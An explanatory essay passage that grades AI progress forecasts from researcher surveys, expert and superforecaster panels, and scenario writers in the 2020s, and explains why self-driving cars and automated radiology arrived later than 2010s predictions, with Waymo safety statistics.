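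Small changes in wording had large effects. Half of the respondents chose a year for each probability, and the other half chose a probability for each of several years. In 2023, those who chose years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years ahead, while those who chose probabilities put it 34 years ahead. That gap is larger than the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The shift was probably real, though, because even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 forecast from both versions combined, which was 37 years.

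Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Of the 32 milestones in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected dates of 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was only one year. Of the 18 milestones that could be compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so perhaps researchers' general impression of AI had changed more than their view of the obstacles to each task.

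About 15% of invited researchers took part, so AI enthusiasts could have skewed the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants and compared them with many of the researchers who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected human-level AI earlier than others did, so a survey that represented them proportionately would have produced a slightly earlier date.

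AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, nearly three decades after AI actually solved one. The experts whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed in 2025 were more hopeful, though the question they answered also counted solutions that AI substantially helped to produce.

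### Company leaders, experts and the public

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public and found that it expected human-level AI sooner than researchers did. This fits Mitchell's account of a public carried away by what it hears about AI. More recent evidence suggests the opposite.

Most of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by Murphy and colleagues. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Many of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research. The organisers weight their answers to match the population, but people who enjoy forecasting surveys may still follow AI news more closely than most people do.

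On questions about the pace of AI in the first three rounds, the median member of the public expected less progress than the median expert 71% of the time and more progress 21% of the time. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public's median was 12%. The public was more cautious about capability as well as deployment. 23% of experts thought AI would have essentially mastered FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

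The heads of AI companies expected much faster progress than either group. Murphy and colleagues took the leaders' views from public statements. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. On jobs, Amodei said AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.

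These comparisons are rougher than those between groups on the panel, because the leaders chose their own definitions and mostly gave no probabilities. The panel gives a median, while a leader's remark in an interview may be a best case or a most likely date. Hassabis's range extends to 2035, so the leaders disagree by several years. Even so, the gap between the leaders and the experts is too large for wording alone to explain.

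LEAP's organisers found little sign that people in the industry side with their bosses or that economists are the sceptics. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), which is too few to show what the staff of those companies generally think.

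Superforecasters were close to the experts in 2025, and when they differed they usually expected slower progress. For example, they thought driverless cars would have only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. By the following spring, they expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 survey round, in which panelists forecast AI's time horizon on a benchmark run by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the best AI system completes 80% of the time. It was an hour and a half when the survey opened.

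| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups almost agreed about 2026, but their forecasts for later years diverged. In the public's median forecasts, the time horizon doubles in about eight months, then takes about ten years to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings. Nothing in the benchmark suggests such an abrupt slowdown. Perhaps many people based their near-term forecasts on the current figure and their long-term forecasts on a general feeling that big changes take a long time. Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one.

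In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. If the panel did reach that agreement, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

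LEAP's experts put the chance that AGI happens at all at 80%. If it does, they gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, since the medians may come from different people, but it is a fairer figure to compare with the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey. By this comparison, LEAP's experts look about a decade more cautious, even though their definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

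Some specialists expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, and they had moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. LEAP's experts had answered six months earlier, without that estimate.

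A superhuman AI researcher is also narrower than a system that can do every office job. The time between the two depends on whether automated research would greatly speed up other technological progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that it would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. People who accept the argument have reason to expect AGI soon after automated researchers, while people who reject it can consistently expect automated researchers in 2027 and AGI in 2050.

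### The trouble with "rapid progress"

One of LEAP's best-known results was partly a mistake in reporting. In the first round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers' 2025 announcement, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

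But the organisers hadn't asked for a chance. They had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that progress will really be rapid. If it is, she expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, she expects a share *b* to choose it anyway. The share she should expect on average is

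*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

This equals *p* for every value of *p* only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Otherwise the two can match only by coincidence. If she expects 80% of panelists to recognize rapid progress and 10% to see it where there is none, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a chance of about 19%. If she expects 60% and 20%, the same answer means she gives it a chance of about 8%. She might also give the share she thinks most likely instead of the average, and then nobody could work out her probability from her answer.

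The organisers asked in this way because they wanted to pay people for accurate forecasts, and no outside test could settle which of three long descriptions had come true. They planned to let the panel decide. After critics pointed out the problem, the organisers corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Critics also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists who expected less had no lower option. LEAP's questions about measurable quantities don't have these problems, so the differences between experts and the public don't depend on the faulty question.

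### Who thinks AI will be good

The groups also differ in how beneficial they expect AI to be. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. The public, the least optimistic group, also forecast the slowest progress.

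Opinions depended on which effect the organisers asked about. Nearly three quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with about half of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts expected people to get better, while the public was split between 36.9% who expected people to get better and 39% who expected them to get worse. But about two thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

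AI researchers can be hopeful and alarmed at once. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want to slow or stop its development if she thinks it is coming too fast for anyone to make it safe.

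## Were the forecasts of the 2020s too optimistic?

Many forecasts from the 2020s gave probabilities and deadlines, so we can grade them more strictly than Simon's or Minsky's predictions. Most of the ones about AI capabilities were too low, but some were close and a few were too high.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

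| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

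If these figures are the probabilities given to progress at least as fast as what occurred, an unbiased group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were far below that, but there were only four questions, and their results were not independent because better language models improved all four. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% receives 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

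The same people expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Superforecasters expected less than experts did from both AI and green technology, so their forecasts were more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI in mathematics.

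Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that continued the current trend and one that predicted no change. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This comparison covers all 38 questions; on the AI benchmarks alone, a no-change rule would have done very badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

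One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Benchmarks rose faster than other measures

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress a year earlier. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In June 2022 a Google model scored about 50%. Forecasters also guessed too low in a follow-up contest for 2023.

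Accounts differ on who did worst. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts missed by more than forecasters did. The contests therefore don't show whether knowing about AI helps more than being good at forecasting.

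Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded a wider set of questions. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 of them in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each, Prieto looked at where the true value fell in the range of outcomes the Metaculus crowd had thought possible. If a crowd has no bias, about a tenth of true values should fall in the lowest tenth of its range, a tenth in the next, and so on.

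Over all 69 questions he found no evidence of bias, but the crowd erred in opposite directions on different kinds of question. It expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers on various AI topics. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though chance could explain the difference. When the crowd was too hopeful, it tended to be badly wrong, with the true value falling in the bottom tenth of its forecast range more often than between there and the middle.

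Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. One set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. His benchmark result is more relevant to whether people expected AI capabilities too soon, and it is consistent with the results of the 2022 tournament.

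### Dates from AI researchers

AI researchers seemed at first to have done much better. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The writer Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked the list in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. The only miss outside the researchers' 90% range was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten the best human players. The median date for writing a school history essay was 2023, and he judged that AI had managed it that year.

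AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers forecast, and none came later. For eight of the nine, researchers had put the chance of success that early below 10%. Some milestones had already been met when the survey was run. An AI program beat leading poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median researcher expected this in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that the survey would only ask about milestones that had not yet been met. But judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, met five other milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

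The 2016 survey's good marks also depended on Alexander grading it in 2023, when nobody could yet say whether its most distant dates were too late. One of those dates was 2066, for proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, which AI did about forty years early.

The largest misses have been in mathematics. In December 2024, for example, researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is about the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved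 math’s most famous problem*). The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted the proof.

The researchers had expected to wait thirty years but waited less than two. LEAP's experts did better but were still far too cautious, with a median forecast of only a 10% chance of such a result by 2027. Todd, who is usually more bullish than most, had said 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people Todd could find who had foreseen the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

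The 2054 date looks wrong on any reasonable reading of the question. Even if the Riemann proof doesn't count because a human mathematician also worked on it, OpenAI's AI-produced solution to another Millennium problem had come out in September, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so his October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts includes his own. The table adds results that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

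| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | at least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

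The revenue figures are "annualized", meaning that they multiply a recent month's sales by twelve.

The experts appear to have done worst on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that they expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro only at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost as soon as the December 2025 survey closed. However, the test had only 15 hard problems, so each one solved adds nearly seven points, and 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had solved one each. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

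On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this was already in the range panelists expected for the end of December. It was also above the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

AI use at work also grew faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

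Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some interest in showing that the sceptics were wrong. But most of the numbers come from questions with fixed wording and deadlines, and he reports his own misses. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. He also thinks his median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

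Todd found company leaders' forecasts only slightly too early, and wrote that anyone who heard them say something would happen in six months and assumed six to eighteen would have "done pretty well". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. This unsigned website tracks loud public predictions, several of them by company leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true.

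The two findings may be compatible. The website marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late scores the same as one that never comes true. It also selects the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably bolder than what the same people usually say. Its 20% success rate is based on only five settled cases, so it is weak evidence about leaders in general.

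### Forecasts that came close

Some people forecast 2025 very well. At the start of the year, the AI Digest, which explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median answers with what happened.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
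| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high for SWE-Bench Verified. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found that many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high score that made their models look dangerous.

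These 421 people were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even this group underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by nearly half, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an old starting figure, but tripling the right one in a year would still have produced only about $19 billion.

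Among these respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean anything. So we can't judge whose date for human-level AI to believe by how well they forecast next year's benchmarks.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was one of the few detailed forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a change that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%.

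Weighting each category of prediction equally gave an overall figure of between 58% and 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75%. Results varied widely by subject. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On time horizons, progress was 66% as fast as in the chart that accompanied the scenario, but that chart contained an error, and progress was 104% as fast as in a corrected curve.

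Both graders had helped write the scenario, so they had a reason to be generous, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and concluded that they had been too fast about the first year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by then had been less than 4%. Many readers took the scenario for hype, but it may turn out to have been too slow about its second year.

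### Why people guessed low

Todd blames some of his errors on how he read benchmark scores. When a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both multiply the score by two. He had thought of it as being like a rise from 10% to 12%, because both add two points. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the doublings are all the same size:

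log 4 − log 2 = log 20 − log 10 = log 2

Suppose a model scores 2% on a new test and another model scores 4% six months later. One forecaster expects the score to keep doubling every six months, and another expects it to rise by two percentage points every six months.

| Months from start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| Straight line | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

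Their forecasts differ by only two points after a year, too little to notice on a test this hard, but by 52 points after two and a half years.

A score above 50% can't double, so the doubling has to slow down. One way to model this is to double the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of the probability *p*. Then 10% becomes 18%, 50% becomes 67% and 90% becomes only 95%. Repeated doubling of the odds gives an S-shaped curve that looks almost flat at first, then steep, then almost flat again.

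Someone who sees only the flat early part of a progress curve will probably think that progress is slow. Models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, many people therefore expected meaningful progress to take years. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76%.

Forecasting is hard even when the shape of the curve is known, because progress comes in jumps. OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, but the score didn't reach 41% until the end of 2025. Some forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified had reasoned that the benchmark was on the steep part of its S-curve and would soon be near the top.

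Todd's other explanation is that he expected a fast trend to slow down. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Guessing this way is normally sensible, since an unusually good year tends to include some luck, but this time the faster pace continued.

LEAP's experts may have reasoned in the same way. For the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December, it has to double about every seven months, which is close to METR's original estimate of the long-run trend since 2019. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had just estimated that it was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate it would reach roughly 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of the year, about what Todd predicted.

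Superforecasters may also have brought habits from slower-moving subjects. Most of them earned their reputation on questions about world politics, where forecasts of little change in the next year or two are usually right. This would help explain why they were the most cautious group in the 2022 tournament. But nobody has tested the idea directly, and it doesn't explain why they overestimated green hydrogen. Perhaps they expected both AI and hydrogen to progress at a moderate pace. One company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, but hydrogen gets cheaper only as many firms build and run expensive plants.

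AI researchers seem to have had a different habit, which was to give about the same waiting time whenever they were asked. Alexander connects this with "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had kept giving the same wait.

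A forecast that always puts a milestone the same number of years away can seem accurate for a while. In 2016, researchers said AI was seven years from writing a decent school essay, and they were right. In 2022, when it was only a few months away, they still said three years. Their 2054 date for a famous mathematics problem was almost exactly thirty years away at the time. This suggests that many of them meant something like "hard, but not impossible" and gave a number because the survey required one.

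### The economy changed about as slowly as forecasters expected

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. In 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while".

AI companies' fast revenue growth doesn't contradict this. Even if all of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 counted as American output, it would be only about a third of 1% of US GDP. Revenue can grow fivefold in a year from such a low level before it shows up clearly in national statistics.

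The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey also expected the public to become more worried than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Some had expected job losses to push it above 5%. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast AI's effects on society less accurately than they forecast benchmark scores partly because there is less good data on those effects to extrapolate from.

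If AI has begun to affect employment, the effect may show in the hiring of beginners. People with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies in 2023 and about 7% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about it in late 2025. The panelists disagreed about the cause, with some pointing to AI and others to the economy.

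## Why did self-driving cars and automated radiology take longer than forecast?

In the 2010s, many people expected far too much of AI on the roads and in hospitals. Carmakers and reporters promised self-driving cars by 2020, and a leading AI researcher said it was already time to stop training radiologists. AI now drives taxis and helps doctors read scans, but on a much smaller scale than these people expected. By contrast, most people who forecast AI capabilities in the 2020s expected too little.

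### Promises for 2020

Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with the self-driving cars that hadn't arrived. She listed several forecasts:

- In 2015 the Guardian ran the headline "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver".
- In 2016 Business Insider wrote that "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020".
- Several carmakers named 2020 as the year they would bring self-driving cars to market.
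- In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that a year later there would be "over a million cars with full self-driving".

Many readers may have believed the headlines, but they are weak evidence of what the public as a whole expected.

Whether these forecasts were right depends on what "self-driving" means. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, explains the scale that engineers use. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, for example within one city. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and none exists yet. Tesla sells a program called Full Self-Driving but adds the word "Supervised", so cars that use it don't fulfil Musk's promise.

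A prediction in 2015 that driverless cars would carry paying passengers around one city by 2020 would have been correct. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Forecasters were wrong to expect millions of such cars by 2020.

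### Driverless cars in late 2026

In October 2026 Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 cars and served 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Bloomberg estimated that over 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, together more than half the fleet (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million rides in California in September, or 51,000 a day.

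*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) gives a partly crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December. Together, the two companies had about one car for every 1,800 that Business Insider had expected six years earlier. Other American and Chinese companies also run driverless taxis, but far too few to close that gap.

Tesla said in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say how many of those miles had a human supervisor. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that they had driven just over one million unsupervised miles by early September. In late October, after Musk had declared victory over Waymo based on one week's mileage in Austin, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla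 nationally.

Self-driving cars have a much better record on safety than on meeting forecasts. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had three crashes involving serious injury or death, while Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common than among human drivers.

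These are the company's own figures, but IIHS independently checked crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The researchers first had to filter out minor crashes, because until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police. Only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged seemed serious enough for a typical driver to report. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

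Neither study provides much evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's main cities, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its rivals' crash rates.

### The last errors are the rarest

Most driving consists of a few common situations, such as following another car or stopping at a red light. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from a huge variety of very rare ones, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. People handle these without much thought, but the perception and movement involved are often harder for machines than chess. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox.

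An invented example shows how rare situations stretch out a project. Suppose a prototype fails in the following situations and handles everything else.

| Kinds of situation | How often each kind occurs | Failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10,000 miles | 100,000 |
| 100 | Once in a million miles | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 1,000 |

At first the car fails about once every 900 miles. The engineers soon find and fix all ten common problems, which removes 90% of the failures. Someone who took a demonstration ride at this stage would probably think the car was almost finished. Fixing the next hundred problems removes about 90% of the remaining failures, and the car now fails once every 100,000 miles. If every failure caused a crash, its crash rate would still be about three times the rate of police-recorded crashes for the average American vehicle.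 The thousand remaining problems are so rare that a test fleet driving a million miles would encounter only about ten of them.

Each tenfold improvement in this example requires ten times as many fixes. Real progress need not slow down that much. Systems trained on large amounts of data can handle some situations that were not in the data, and engineers can simulate others. When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can contact a human agent for more information. The company says this help is part of the reason it could expand safely.

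A single rare event can seriously set back a self-driving car program. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began pulling over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

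### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Even if engineers had built a safe enough car by 2020, they would have struggled to prove it. About one person dies in a crash for every 100 million miles Americans drive. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can reject a value of *p* with 95% confidence if it would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate we can't reject satisfies

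(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that its fleet's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need to log 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND research institute (cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

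Each death increases the distance required. With one death, the company would need about 470 million miles to reach the same conclusion, and with two it would need about 630 million. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the two death rates are so close. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles, over which the safer fleet would still have more than forty deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's method relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism is fair, but it matters less with forty deaths than with two or three.

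Waymo was adding around 50 million miles every three months in June, and its total has probably passed 300 million since then. However, people died in at least two crashes involving its cars in 2025, both after another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, so the simple formula no longer applies. The company says it still hasn't driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths. It can draw firm conclusions about serious injuries sooner, because they are more common and Waymo's rate differs so much from that of human drivers.

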